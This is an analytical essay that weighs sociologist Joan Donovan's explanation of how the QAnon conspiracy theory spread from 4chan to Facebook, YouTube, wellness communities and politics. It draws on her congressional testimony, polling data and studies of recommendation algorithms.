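# Joan Donovan on how QAnon spread across platforms

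## QAnon, Joan Donovan and the sources for her views

QAnon is a movement based on the false claim that Donald Trump, while president, was secretly fighting a cabal of child-abusing elites. It began in October 2017 with anonymous posts on the message board 4chan, and three years later one of its supporters won a seat in Congress. Congress and the press asked experts to explain how that had happened, including Joan Donovan, a sociologist who directed research at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy. She put much of the blame on the large social media companies. She got many of her facts from other people, so how far to trust her explanation depends partly on those sources.

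### What QAnon's followers believed

*The Making of QAnon*, by the investigative group Bellingcat, reconstructs the first weeks in detail from old 4chan threads. On October 28, 2017, a user of /pol/, a 4chan board full of racism and right-wing conspiracy theories, predicted that the authorities would arrest Hillary Clinton two days later. Another anonymous user replied, and soon took the name "Q Clearance Patriot", shortened to Q, and hinted at being a military officer in Trump's inner circle. Followers call Q's posts "drops", and by January 2021 there were almost 5,000 of them. The earliest went unnoticed. Q won an audience with later drops, and nobody on 4chan rediscovered the first ones until November 11.

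In the story that developed, the cabal worshipped Satan and ate children, and nearly anyone who defied Trump might belong to it. Followers expected an event they called "the Storm", in which the military would arrest the whole group and tribunals would execute or imprison them. Q told this story in cryptic fragments, often long lists of leading questions for readers to answer themselves. Believers also searched Trump's public remarks for coded messages. Q's predictions failed from the start (the second drop claimed Clinton was already in detention), but Q could excuse any failure with the slogan "disinformation is necessary", which let believers keep the parts of the theory they liked.

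Little of this was new. Pizzagate, an earlier conspiracy theory, held that Clinton and other prominent Democrats abused and sacrificed children, using restaurants as a front. Bellingcat found at least 45,027 mentions of it on /pol/ in the year before Q's first post. Because of the theory, an armed man had already gone to a Washington pizza parlor to look for captives in a basement that did not exist, and had fired his weapon there. Pizzagate's followers had hunted for code words in hacked Democratic Party emails, and in Bellingcat's view the excitement faded because there were only so many emails to read. Q kept posting new drops. Q also borrowed freely. In one early drop, Q cited an obscure, months-old statement by the congressman Trey Gowdy that had appeared in a /pol/ thread less than a week before.

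Decoding drops made followers participants as well as an audience. Someone could read a drop, look for a match in the day's news, and then argue about the find in a group or turn it into a YouTube video. According to Tech Policy Press, researchers who observed 20 QAnon Facebook groups described members building "home-grown" expertise while rejecting established news media and scientific consensus.

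Donovan made a similar point in October 2020, as recorded in the House Intelligence Committee transcript *Misinformation, Conspiracy Theories, and "Infodemics"* (2020). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether someone could plant absurd stories inside QAnon to set its factions against each other and make the theory collapse. Donovan doubted it. She said the extra excitement might only lead the platforms' software to circulate the material further, and that these followers had no single idea to defend: "Part of it is the discussion itself." If she was right, disproving a drop would do little harm to the movement, because followers could join in arguing over what the failure meant.

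### Donovan and her team

Donovan studied social movements and the technology they use before she studied QAnon. She earned a doctorate in sociology and science studies at the University of California, San Diego, wrote about the Occupy protests, and then studied how white supremacists use DNA ancestry tests. After leading research on media manipulation at the institute Data & Society, she moved to Harvard to run the Shorenstein Center's Technology and Social Change project. Her colleague there Brian Friedberg, an ethnographer of online communities, had followed QAnon since it appeared on 4chan. Harvard closed the project in August 2023, and Donovan became an assistant professor at Boston University the next month. She later alleged that pressure from Facebook's owner, Meta, had forced her out of Harvard, which Harvard denies.

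Her background in social movements shows in her testimony. When asked at the House hearing how online hate groups differed from older ones, she talked about organizing. She said white supremacists had been early adopters of one communication technology after another, and social media now let them raise money and broadcast their events without first having to hoax a journalist. She looked at QAnon in much the same way, focusing more on how people used these tools than on the psychology of belief.

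*Definitions*, in her team's Media Manipulation Casebook, defines disinformation as deliberately false or misleading information, often spread for political gain or profit. Misinformation is a broader term for false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Someone who invents a drop knowing it is false is spreading disinformation, while a follower who believes it and passes it on is spreading misinformation. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, and Donovan mostly used the broader term in her testimony.

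Media manipulation is different again because it concerns how people win attention, whether or not the message is false. The Technology and Social Change Project's *The Media Manipulation Casebook Code Book* (2020) defines it as a process in which people exploit features of an information system to attract public attention and influence debate through "deceptive, creative, or unfair means". The team did not regard it as bad in itself; activists under heavy censorship may also resort to it.

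### The life cycle of media manipulation

The Casebook is the team's online collection of case studies, and the October 2020 code book describes its method. Donovan and her colleagues based their model on three years of fieldwork, online and offline, into how journalists, technologists and civil society groups cope with manipulation campaigns. They wrote up every case in the same five stages so that readers could compare campaigns. QAnon fits the stages roughly as follows.

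1. Planning and origins. The people behind a campaign, whom the team calls operators, prepare it, often in private. For QAnon this is /pol/ in October 2017, where Q tried out themes that were already popular. When the evidence does not show with confidence who ran a campaign, the team codes the responsibility as "Unclear".
2. Seeding. Operators and participants spread the material where they expect to find their target audience. Two 4chan moderators and a YouTube conspiracy theorist worked together to carry Q's messages beyond the board, and a forum on Reddit was one of the first stops.
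3. Responses by industry, activists, politicians and journalists. The team treats this as the usual turning point, since attention from institutions can make a campaign succeed, and even critical reporting belongs here. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had called Q "a patriot" in recorded videos, won a seat in the House of Representatives in November 2020.
4. Mitigation. Companies, governments, journalists or civil society groups try to limit the damage, as Facebook and Twitter did in 2020 when they removed QAnon groups and accounts.
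5. Adjustment. Manipulators adapt to the new conditions, and if they succeed, this stage becomes the first stage of another cycle. The message board 8chan, Q's home after 4chan, went offline in 2019 when it lost its domain registration. It came back as 8kun, mostly as a host for QAnon boards.

The model fits QAnon least well at the beginning. It suits a planned, short-lived hoax, such as one from February 2018 described in the Media Manipulation Casebook, in which a photograph of a stranger wrongly identified as the Parkland school gunman moved from 4chan to the conspiracy site Infowars and then to mainstream media. QAnon ran for years, and its followers wrote much of it as they went.

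Donovan's own team tended to emphasise the operators' role. In an opinion article for The Hill, *QAnon proves internet companies aren't up to the task of defending democracy*, Friedberg attributed QAnon's growth to media manipulation "by a small group of motivated actors". Melanie Smith, head of analysis at the network-analysis firm Graphika, told the House committee that fake accounts and foreign actors may have played a part at times, but that QAnon appeared to be a homegrown movement of real users. Both descriptions can be right for different periods. Friedberg's phrase suits late 2017, when a handful of promoters took Q beyond 4chan, but it seems a poor description of 2020, when a great many people were adding to the story.

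The team also openly stated the model's limits. They chose cases for their novelty, scale and quality of evidence, so the collection is not a representative sample, and the code book contains a warning against drawing statistics or trends from it. If a stage has little detail, that may only be because no credible evidence survives. The life cycle puts events in order, but it cannot establish that one stage caused the next, or how much of QAnon's growth would have happened anyway.

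### Her testimony, interviews and publications

Donovan's views on QAnon come from her testimony to two congressional committees, press and radio interviews, and work she and her team published. Most of this material is expert interpretation, drawing on the decade or so she had spent watching groups organize online. Her experience is a reasonable guide to how QAnon worked and why it held people's interest, but less so to how many people were involved, for which she relied on others' figures.

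The House Intelligence Committee hearing of October 15, 2020 is the most useful single source. Donovan appeared with three other witnesses: Smith; Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute; and Cindy Otis, a former CIA officer who was then a vice president at the Alethea Group, which investigates disinformation. The committee's Republicans were invited but did not attend. Donovan's spoken answers contain her best material on QAnon. For example, she said it had "so many ways in" and changed with breaking news, such as the jailing of the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

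The written version, Donovan (2020), *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD*, has only three sentences about QAnon. In one, she told the committee that the companies' inaction had let the movement gather a large following, "where estimates of exposure are in the tens of millions". Her footnote cites an NBC News story of August 2020 by Ari Sen and Brandy Zadrozny, whose headline puts the membership of QAnon groups on Facebook in the millions. More people may well have seen QAnon posts than joined a group, but Donovan did not explain how membership in the millions implied exposure in the tens of millions.

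Even a sound exposure figure would be limited evidence of QAnon's effects. At the same hearing, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, pressed Jankowicz for evidence that disinformation was dismantling democracy. He said that millions of people seeing QAnon would not satisfy him and that he wanted "something more than eyeballs".

Donovan had a good reason to rely on reporters. She told the committee that researchers had great difficulty seeing what circulated in Facebook's private groups, some of which had tens of thousands of members or more. Otis said that so much research dealt with Twitter because Twitter shared a lot of its data, while Facebook did not. NBC's reporters, however, had obtained documents.

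Of the four witnesses, Smith was the one who presented original measurements of QAnon. Since June 2018, Graphika had made more than 1,100 maps of online conversations, showing which accounts cluster together. In 195 of them, at least one cluster consisted mainly of QAnon supporters. This is evidence that QAnon reached many subjects, but it does not mean that QAnon took up a sixth of online conversation, because Graphika chose which topics to map.

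Six months later, on April 27, 2021, Donovan testified again, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witness list in the committee's *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021) also includes executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. The hearing matters for her general theory of how platforms draw people into unfamiliar communities, but hardly at all for her views on QAnon. Donovan's *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD* (2021) mentions the movement twice, each time in a list of examples, and gives no figures on it. Part of her evidence was the recommendations on her own YouTube home page.

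Neither statement to Congress includes a measurement of QAnon by Donovan or her team. Twelve of the thirty footnotes in the first statement cite work that Donovan wrote or co-wrote, most of it commentary in magazines and newspapers, but she cited NBC for the size of QAnon's following. Friedberg, writing after the November 2020 election, said that "limited data" from polls and reporting suggested that millions of people knew of the movement and might support it. If the team had its own figures on QAnon's growth, these texts were obvious places to use them.

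For *President Trump Is Calling Us to Fight* (2022), Donovan, Fagan and Lee read 469 court documents on 417 people charged over the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol and recorded each defendant's reasons for taking part. They recorded QAnon as a motive for 17 defendants (4.08%). Support for Trump and the belief that the election was rigged were each recorded for 20.62%.

These numbers are rough. Federal agents wrote most of the documents to build a case, not to survey beliefs, and the QAnon total leaves out any follower whose file mentioned only Trump. Donovan and her co-authors cautioned that the percentages show trends within the documents and cannot be generalized to the crowd. The figures also cover only defendants from one day's events and do not show how QAnon spread between platforms.

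The same study is a reason to check her interviews against the publications behind them. In July 2022, the Boston radio station WBUR (2022) introduced a conversation with Donovan by saying that the researchers had gone through 469 pages of court documents and confirmed that most of the attackers were primarily motivated by Trump and his appeals. The study used 469 documents, many of them longer than a page, and recorded support for Trump as a motive for only about a fifth of the defendants, though it was tied for the most common motive.

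## How QAnon moved from message boards into wellness communities and politics

Donovan thought a conspiracy theory could reach a large public by starting with anonymous users and working its way up to people with big audiences, or by starting with a politician and spreading through followers and the press. QAnon's history includes some of both. In her written testimony, Donovan made a similar point about medical conspiracy theories, which she said could come from anonymous posts or from celebrities and politicians whose audiences trusted them.

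### Up from the boards, down from politicians

In the autumn of 2020, Donovan said on Boston Public Radio that some theories begin online and "in a kind of marketing move they're A-B tested", according to the broadcaster WGBH. Marketers run an A/B test by showing two versions of an advertisement or web page to different groups of people, usually chosen at random, and keeping the one that gets more clicks. In her comparison, different audiences pick up different pieces of a conspiracy theory. Once a piece is popular with a large crowd, YouTubers, amateur journalists and media pundits start to repeat it.

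The comparison is loose, and "marketing move" makes the process sound more deliberate than it need have been. A company plans its test and counts the results, but message board users can sort ideas without anyone planning it, because they post a great deal, ignore most of it and copy whatever gets a response. That is roughly what happened with Q's first drops.

Donovan also told WGBH that sometimes "the propaganda comes straight from the top". At the House Intelligence Committee hearing, she called this a "White propaganda feedback loop" and explained, "We know where it is coming from." In the study of propaganda, "white" is an old term for propaganda from an openly named source, while "black" propaganda hides or fakes its source. A reader could easily take the term as racial, because the transcript capitalizes "White" and Donovan also talked about white supremacists that day.

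In Donovan's example, a politician posts a false claim that reaches millions of people directly. Journalists then have to write a story about something that isn't real, because so many people have already seen it. She did not explain how the cycle repeats, but presumably the coverage gives the claim another audience and the politician a reason to post again. She warned that a politician could turn an obscure accusation into news even by denying it.

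Donovan told the committee that when political and media elites hint "with a wink and a nod" that a movement is worth following, potential followers take it as a signal. Trump could help QAnon in this way without endorsing it outright. At a town hall in October 2020, he refused to denounce it, saying he knew "very little" about its followers except that they "fight pedophilia very hard".

### Why it crossed group boundaries

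Donovan's main explanation for QAnon's spread was that people could come to it in so many ways. One was through the Epstein case. Someone could start with real reporting about Epstein's private island and powerful friends, search for more, and find QAnon material that seemed to explain it. Followers had left clues all over the internet for such people to find, which she compared to Easter eggs. She said the platforms rewarded this searching, and that some people spent hours a day sharing what they found.

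The drops seem to have changed less than this suggests. Bimo (2026), in *Repetition, Rumination, and Determinism*, analyzed 4,966 drops and found a good deal of repetition. She argues that researchers have put too much weight on speed and virality when explaining false information online. Perhaps Q kept returning to the same few themes, and followers did much of the work of fitting them to the day's news.

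Donovan thought the pandemic played "a huge role", because people were at home, isolated and looking for information. This fits the timing of QAnon's growth on Facebook, where membership of QAnon groups rose by 120% in March 2020, according to The 19th, a news organization that covers gender and politics. QAnon supporters also promoted *Plandemic*, a video full of false claims about COVID-19 that got about 8 million views before platforms removed it. But Facebook's group recommendations and the approaching election could also have contributed to the rise in membership, so the timing alone doesn't show how much was due to isolation.

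Donovan also said the child abuse claims affected some people so strongly because they had suffered abuse themselves, or knew someone who had, and felt that nobody had protected them. She said these people felt "a sense of duty to uncover this history". Her explanation is plausible, and kinder to believers than most, but she gave no data for it in the interview.

Researchers who have measured the psychology of QAnon's supporters describe them less sympathetically than Donovan does. In *Who Supports QAnon?* (2022), Enders, Uscinski and colleagues used a national survey from March 2020 and found that warmth toward QAnon correlated most strongly (0.41) with the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. A general tendency to see conspiracies behind events correlated less strongly (0.26). The study did not include a history of abuse among its explanatory factors, so it neither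 supports nor contradicts Donovan on that point.

### Anti-vaccine activists, yoga and wellness

In her written testimony, Donovan said that QAnon had "infected" other communities during the pandemic, linking militia groups and gun advocates with anti-vaccine activists. She cited her June 2020 article about misinformation on protests and the pandemic. She also described claims that the Gates Foundation was microchipping people through vaccines, and said such theories could lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

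Donovan did not mention yoga or the wellness business in her statement or at the hearing. Melanie Smith of Graphika was the witness who did. Graphika found a cluster of QAnon supporters in 195 of its maps, including maps of conversations about yoga, alternative medicine, Brexit, a boycott of Nike and the fire at Notre Dame. Smith thought such harmless topics could expose new audiences to conspiracy theories. The maps don't show how many yoga enthusiasts took notice of QAnon.

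Graphika studied Twitter conversations about COVID-19 from January to May 2020. It used software that finds recurring groups of words to identify clusters of accounts using QAnon's language. The number of these clusters rose from 15 in the first week of January to 75 by May 5. The QAnon community grew from less than 3% of the network in February to almost 5% in April, and its members became more likely to follow one another.

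People can use QAnon's language without agreeing with it. One of the later clusters consisted of left-leaning "Resist" accounts, which Graphika thought might be discussing or criticizing the theory. The rise from 15 to 75 is therefore better evidence that more groups were talking about QAnon than that more of them believed it.

The same study provides the best evidence on wellness, though it is indirect. The researchers looked for "bridges", meaning hashtags, topics and accounts that connected QAnon clusters to otherwise largely separate communities. Pandemic hashtags such as #BillGatesVirus ranked highest in particular weeks, but religious and spiritual ones were more consistent. #Catholic was the strongest overall, and #astrology, #gemini and #spiritual scored highly every week. Graphika took this as support for a "New Age to QAnon pipeline" that other researchers had observed, in which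 health and wellness influencers introduce their followers to QAnon. However, astrology hashtags are only loosely related to wellness, and Catholicism is not part of the New Age. The result also suggests that the pandemic sped up a spread that had other causes.

Most of the accounts that acted as bridges had only about 5,000 followers, and none was influential within QAnon. This fits poorly with Donovan's view that influencers carry a theory to the wider public, unless small accounts make the first contact and larger ones join later.

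The 19th reported that several conspiracy theories appeared to have migrated from 4chan to Instagram through beauty and wellness influencers on YouTube, who used to share material about oils and crystals. Its main expert, Quinnipiac University journalism professor Rich Hanley, said that QAnon had "seeped into the suburban consciousness of American women", many of whom spread it without realizing, and that children were the key to its appeal. The hashtag #SaveTheChildren had a large part in this. The article has no count of the influencers involved or the followers they persuaded.

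### From 4chan to the news

In *Tracing Normiefication* (2020), De Zeeuw, Hagen and colleagues tracked mentions of QAnon on several platforms during 2017 and 2018 to study how it spread in its first year. The title comes from "normie", web slang for an ordinary person outside a fringe online group. They found a clear incubation period on /pol/, after which QAnon quickly moved to larger platforms, notably YouTube and Reddit. News organizations began to cover it only when it moved offline, and their coverage briefly increased engagement on the other platforms.

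That order supports Donovan's account of an upward route. It also supports part of her feedback loop, since coverage led to more activity, but the increase was brief. The study covers a period too early to test what she said about the pandemic, and its count of mentions includes those by critics and reporters.

QAnon's popularity on bigger forums, such as Reddit's The_Donald, probably also brought newcomers to the extreme-right boards, according to OILab's *The Birth of QAnon*. Regulars there often mocked them as "normies".

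Pew Research Center's *5 facts about the QAnon conspiracy theories* (2020) includes a study of the 100 most viewed YouTube news channels in December 2019. About 5% of their videos mentioned QAnon, and 11 channels made 80% of those videos. Eight of the 11 were still mentioning it in September 2020, and four of those eight did so in at least half of their videos. This fits Donovan's description of influencers adopting a theory that has caught on, and it means a fairly small number of people could have had a large effect.

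Yini Zhang and colleagues, in *How a peripheral ideology becomes mainstream* (2024), came closest to testing the A/B comparison. They tracked the tweets and follower counts of 242 Twitter accounts with QAnon keywords in their profiles, and searched for news stories that quoted the accounts. Tweets that praised their side or attacked opponents got more retweets, though not more followers. As accounts gained retweets and followers, news outlets, mostly right-wing ones, became more likely to use their tweets. The accounts responded to their success by posting more tweets of the same kind, especially attacks.

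So these accounts adjusted to what their audience rewarded, and partisan media picked up what had already proved popular. University at Buffalo's *Study explores how QAnon went from fringe to mainstream on Twitter* (2023) sorts news outlets into five groups, from hyper-liberal to hyper-conservative. The overwhelming majority of stories quoting QAnon tweets appeared in partisan outlets, while others used the tweets mainly for analysis, so "mainstream" in the headline has a narrower meaning than it seems to. The study covers only Twitter accounts that advertised their support for QAnon. Retweets tended to come before coverage, but the study's method can't rule out that a big news event caused both.

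The evidence for Donovan's upward route is fairly good, at least for the early period. There are many examples of the downward route, but none of this research measures how much Trump or other politicians added to QAnon's spread.

### How many people believed it

Far more Americans heard of QAnon in 2020 than came to believe in it. In a Pew Research Center survey that ended on March 2, 23% of US adults said they had heard at least a little about it. By early September, 47% had, though only 9% had heard "a lot", up from 3%. Pew asked the same people both times, so the first survey may have caused part of the rise by making them notice the name.

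Awareness of QAnon also does not reliably indicate sympathy for it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard of QAnon (55% against 39%), and among Democrats with high political knowledge the figure was 85%. Many of these people had probably read about it in the news. Of everyone who had heard of it, 74% thought it was bad for the country and 20%, or about 9% of all adults, thought it was good.

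Two other surveys from that autumn give similar figures. Schaffner (2020), in *Survey on QAnon and Conspiracy Beliefs*, questioned 4,057 adults online in September for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism. In ISD's *QAnon and Conspiracy Beliefs* (2020), 19% had heard of and believed at least one of four QAnon claims, 7% believed more than one, and fewer than 1% believed all four. Uscinski and Enders (2021), in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon*, found that 6.8% of people surveyed in October agreed with the statement "I believe in QAnon".

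Uscinski and Enders argue that journalists greatly exaggerated QAnon's growth. In a longer paper, Enders and colleagues used six polls, four national and two of Floridians, in which people rated the "QAnon movement" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The national average was 21 in August 2019, 25 in March 2020, 24 in June and 16 in October. The researchers called support for QAnon "meager and stable". In Florida, QAnon scored only two points higher than Fidel Castro.

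In March 2020, about three quarters of adults had never heard of QAnon, according to Pew, so many of the people rating it must have been guessing from the name. The drop in the average rating to 16 by October may reflect people learning what QAnon was and disliking it. An average could also hide a small group of growing enthusiasts, though a check for a split between people who loved QAnon and people who hated it did not find one. Even with these problems, it is hard to see how belief could have grown nearly as fast as awareness in 2020.

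Polls by PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, suggest that belief in QAnon later grew. In PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*, the share of "QAnon believers" rose from 14% in March 2021 to 18% a year later. FFRF, a secularist campaign group, reported that the newest figure was 23% after two years. These believers generally agreed that Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the government, media and finance, that a coming storm will sweep away the elites, and that patriots have to resort to violence.

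PRRI's three statements do not mention QAnon by name, which probably explains much of the gap between 7% and 14%. Uscinski and Enders found that 35% of Americans agreed that government and Hollywood elites were running a massive child sex trafficking racket, but most of those who agreed did not say they believed in QAnon. Uscinski and Enders regard such fears as older than the movement. The trends do not necessarily conflict either, because the six polls end in October 2020 and PRRI's begin in March 2021.

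Donovan was right that QAnon had become widely known. Her figure of "tens of millions" exposed to it is plausible, given that 47% of adults, well over 100 million people, had at least heard the name. But the polls offer little evidence that QAnon was winning over the public in 2020, though a movement supported by 7% of adults can still do damage. Enders and colleagues suggested that its support might be "deeper than it is wide".

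### QAnon in politics since 2021

QAnon had more reach among politicians than one would expect from its poll numbers. Enders and colleagues counted more than 80 pro-QAnon candidates in the 2020 congressional primaries. At least two candidates who had engaged with the theory won seats that November, according to Pew.

In their 2022 book *Meme Wars*, Donovan, Friedberg and the journalist Emily Dreyfuss placed QAnon in a longer history that runs from the Occupy protests of 2011 to the attack on the Capitol. The pandemic, which Donovan emphasized in her 2020 interviews, comes near the end of that history. The book is about memes, the slogans and images that people copy and adapt, and QAnon's slogans have lasted better than its predictions.

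According to QAnon, Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021 should have been impossible. Religion News Service described an existential crisis in which some followers gave up and others explained away the failed prediction. Trump then used QAnon more openly than he had as president. In 2022 he reposted an image of himself wearing a Q pin, with the words "The Storm is Coming". WHYY's *4 years after the Capitol riot, why QAnon hasn’t gone away* reported that Kash Patel, who later became FBI director, had helped recruit QAnon influencers to Trump's platform, Truth Social.

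By 2026, QAnon slogans were appearing on government accounts. Matthew Hannah, a scholar of conspiracy theories, collected examples in Salon's *The long afterlife of QAnon conspiracy theories haunting American politics*. The Labor Department posted "Patriots are in Control" over a picture of Trump in January, and the White House used the same phrase with a photograph of a fighter pilot in March. The account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Trust the Plan". Hannah thinks QAnon has changed from a conspiracy theory into a political vocabulary.

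Sommer (2026) reported in *Even QAnon Hates Trump Now* that the administration used QAnon slogans and a fake Q drop in June to promote executive orders on quantum computing. One Defense Department account wrote "Where we go one, we go quantum", a play on the movement's motto, "Where we go one, we go all". Sommer thought the most likely motive was trolling. Whatever the motive, the posts are white propaganda in Donovan's sense because everyone could see who was posting them.

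Followers did not all react as Donovan's model might suggest. Hannah wrote that the official posts had excited conspiracy theorists, who took them as an endorsement. Sommer found prominent QAnon promoters who were furious, and those Sommer quoted complained that Trump had tried to block the release of the Epstein files and had never made the promised arrests. Neither Hannah nor Sommer measured opinion among followers in general. In the PBS report *How Trump's embrace of conspiracy theories kept the Epstein case in the spotlight*, Brangham and Midura said that Trump's own promotion of QAnon had fueled speculation about Epstein. The Epstein story, which Donovan had named in 2020 as one of QAnon's main hooks, was now turning some of the movement's best-known supporters against Trump. Marjorie Taylor Greene, by then out of Congress, called the White House posts "Q-slop" and said QAnon supporters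 at Trump's rallies had embarrassed his team.

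## How recommendation systems and hashtags carried QAnon

People could come to QAnon through yoga, the Epstein case or worry about children. Donovan thought the platforms' software had often introduced them to it by favoring whatever people reacted to. Followers also spread the theory by posting the same hashtags at the same time or by attaching their claims to a cause that almost everyone supports.

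### How ranking by engagement works

No social media feed can show every post. At a Senate hearing in April 2021, Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president of content policy, said that an average user had thousands of posts a day that could appear in her feed. Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27* (2021) includes her description of how Facebook chose among them.

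1. The software collects the posts that a user could see.
2. It predicts how much each one will matter to her. Facebook's signals included how often she liked or commented on posts from the same source, how recent the post was, and whether she tended to respond to that format, such as photos or videos.
3. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
4. Her reactions become data for the next round of predictions.

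A conspiracy theory does well under these rules if it provokes people. A post accusing a film star of abusing children may get comments from believers, strangers who want to argue and the poster's worried sister, and all of them count as engagement. Anyone who shares the post, even to mock it, shows it to another set of friends. Nobody at the company has to favor the theory for this to happen. Senator Chris Coons quoted Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that "people will engage disproportionately with sensationalist and provocative content" if nobody checks it.

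Group recommendations probably mattered more for QAnon than how feeds ranked posts. A ranked feed mostly shows posts from people and pages the user has already chosen, while a suggested group can introduce her to thousands of strangers. Once she joins, the group's posts can appear in her feed.

Bickert denied that Facebook gained from pushing people toward extremes. She said the company lowered the ranking of "borderline" posts, and that a January 2018 change to favor posts from friends and family had cut use of the site by tens of millions of hours a day. Tristan Harris, another witness, replied that Facebook still judged itself by measures of engagement, such as the number of visits. Both may be right, since a company can give up some hours of use and still rank posts by how people respond. That change would not necessarily have hurt QAnon either, because posts about child trafficking could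 also come from friends and family.

### Hidden virality and the planted story

Donovan told the House Intelligence Committee that Facebook had been redesigned to recommend groups, citing reporting by Brandy Zadrozny of NBC. She said that recommending private groups was producing "what we call hidden virality", by which she meant wide circulation that outside researchers could not measure.

If outsiders cannot see what circulates in private groups, neither could Donovan, so hidden virality is a good reason to demand data from Facebook but poor evidence of how far QAnon had spread there. Reporters could, however, count followers. According to Nieman Lab's *QAnon Facebook groups are growing at a rapid pace around the world*, The Guardian documented more than 170 QAnon groups, pages and accounts on Facebook and Instagram, with over 4.5 million followers in total, while Facebook was still recommending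 QAnon groups. That total counts people more than once if they followed more than one group, page or account.

Donovan doubted Representative Krishnamoorthi's plan to plant rival stories inside QAnon because she thought recommendation systems respond to excitement, whatever causes it. If someone forged a drop saying that a popular QAnon YouTuber secretly worked for the cabal, his fans would defend him, his rivals would demand proof, and both sides would make videos about it. A thread that normally gets 20 comments might get 500. The software would detect an unusually busy group, show the thread to more members and suggest the group to more outsiders. Newcomers would then find members arguing about which promoter to trust, with hardly anyone asking whether Q is real.

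She called this "an inverse system of rewards" and said the planted story might or might not disrupt the community. She based her prediction on how the software works and cited no test of it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks on opponents won QAnon accounts retweets but not followers partly supports it. A quarrel might therefore spread widely without recruiting many people, and infighting could also drive members away.

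### Misinformation at scale and the rabbit hole

In *From “Get Big Fast” to “Move Fast and Break things”*, her written statement for the Senate hearing, Donovan (2021) argued that "misinformation-at-scale" resulted from a change in the product. Social networking had connected people to each other, but social media also connected them to content, and the companies measured their success by numbers of users, engagement and advertising revenue.

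Donovan explained the term more clearly when she spoke to the senators. She meant that social media products carry novel and outrageous claims to millions of people faster than accurate, timely and local information can reach them. She said she was not complaining "that someone is wrong on the internet". A false post with a dozen readers would not meet her definition. Because the definition compares two speeds, testing it would require measuring how fast both false and accurate information spread.

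For Donovan, going down the rabbit hole meant getting pulled into an online community whose slang and values are unfamiliar but engrossing. She named four features of social media that can lead someone there:

- Repetition: a person sees the same thing over and over on one platform.
- Redundancy: she sees it on other platforms too, which Donovan said tends to make it feel more true.
- Responsiveness: a search always returns some answer, even a wrong one.
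- Reinforcement: after she has searched for a slogan or keyword, the software keeps connecting her with related content and people.

Someone might repeatedly see "WWG1WGA", the abbreviation of QAnon's motto, in Instagram comments and then under a YouTube video, and search for it. Hardly anyone except followers uses the abbreviation, so followers wrote most of what she finds, and YouTube starts suggesting more of the same. In *Source Hacking*, Donovan and Friedberg (2019) had already discussed search terms with little existing content, which other researchers call "data voids". Because there is so little competing content, manipulators can fill the search results with their own.

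Donovan's written statement called it a misconception that online echo chambers are "hyper-personalized". She thought recommendation software sorted people with similar characteristics into "buckets" and served them similar content in "batches". On this view, a woman might get a QAnon video because other people with similar viewing habits had watched it, even if she had shown no interest in Q herself. By contrast, Harris told the senators that personalization steers each user into "a different rabbit hole of reality", though he also said Donovan would explain it well.

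Donovan went too far in saying that anyone who had recently searched for QAnon would find it between difficult and impossible to escape the recommendations. Facebook users could switch to a chronological feed, and YouTube users could clear their watch and search histories. Many people may not have known about these settings, but that doesn't mean escape was impossible.

### Testing the claim about recommendations

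In one of the most direct tests of Facebook's recommendations, a researcher at the company set up an account in 2019 for Carol Smith, a fictional 41-year-old conservative mother from North Carolina, and described the results in an internal report called "Carol's Journey to QAnon". Kornbluh (2021), in *Karen Kornbluh Written Testimony*, summarized press reports of the test for another Senate committee. Within days, Facebook was recommending QAnon pages and groups to Carol, and within three weeks it suggested an account associated with the Three Percenters, a militia group.

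The test is good evidence that the software could lead a new user to QAnon quickly. Carol had no friends in the movement and no private curiosity about it, so neither can explain the suggestions she got. But she was a single invented user with a particular political profile, so the test could not show how many real conservative mothers got the same suggestions, how many of them joined, or whether any came to believe in Q.

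Kornbluh, who directed a program on technology and democracy at the German Marshall Fund, also cited a figure based on real users, according to which Facebook's recommendations were responsible for 64% of new members of extremist groups in 2016. That was the year before Q's first post, and some of those people would probably have found the groups without the recommendations.

Taipei Times (2020) reported that a Facebook page called "We are 'Q'", which had appeared in recommendations, grew from about 24,000 followers to about 38,000 in a month, although it had posted nothing since February. Recommendations are the most likely explanation, though some people may have found the page by searching or through a link in another group.

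Members also did a lot of recruiting by hand. Kornbluh cited Facebook's internal report on Stop the Steal, the campaign that falsely claimed Trump had won the 2020 election. According to the report, 0.3% of group members sent 30% of the invitations. Facebook's software helped with this too, by suggesting people for members to invite.

Donovan told the senators that her YouTube home page kept recommending livestreams by a white supremacist whom the company had already banned. She had spent countless hours watching this kind of material for her research, so her page shows how YouTube reinforces viewing habits, though it is a poor guide to what most people saw. Kornbluh described a similar result from a test by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. After its researchers had shown an interest in militant movements, YouTube offered them "5 Steps to Organizing a Successful Militia".

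YouTube's own figures suggest that its recommendations had increased viewing of borderline videos but that this effect was shrinking. Alexandra Veitch, the company's government affairs director for the Americas, told the senators that YouTube had made more than 30 changes to its recommendation system from January 2019, and that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. If the changes caused that drop, the old system, which ran for QAnon's first 15 months, had presumably been causing some of the viewing. Veitch did not say how much of this viewing involved QAnon, and the figure excludes people watching channels they subscribed to, who were probably the keenest viewers. She also said that borderline videos made up less than 1% of what Americans watched on YouTube.

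In *The Private Life of QAnon*, Moore, Dahlke and colleagues (2024) checked records of about 21 million website visits by 1,238 American adults between August 24 and December 7, 2020, against a list of 324 QAnon-related websites. The polling company YouGov collected the records by paying members of its panel to install software that logged the address of every website they opened in a browser.

An estimated 3.7% of adults had visited at least one QAnon site (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 5.4%). Over the same period, 39.1% had visited some kind of misinformation site. Half of the visitors to QAnon sites went no more than twice, while one person went 1,483 times. Among people who called themselves very conservative, 11.1% had visited a QAnon site, compared with 3.0% of those who were very liberal.

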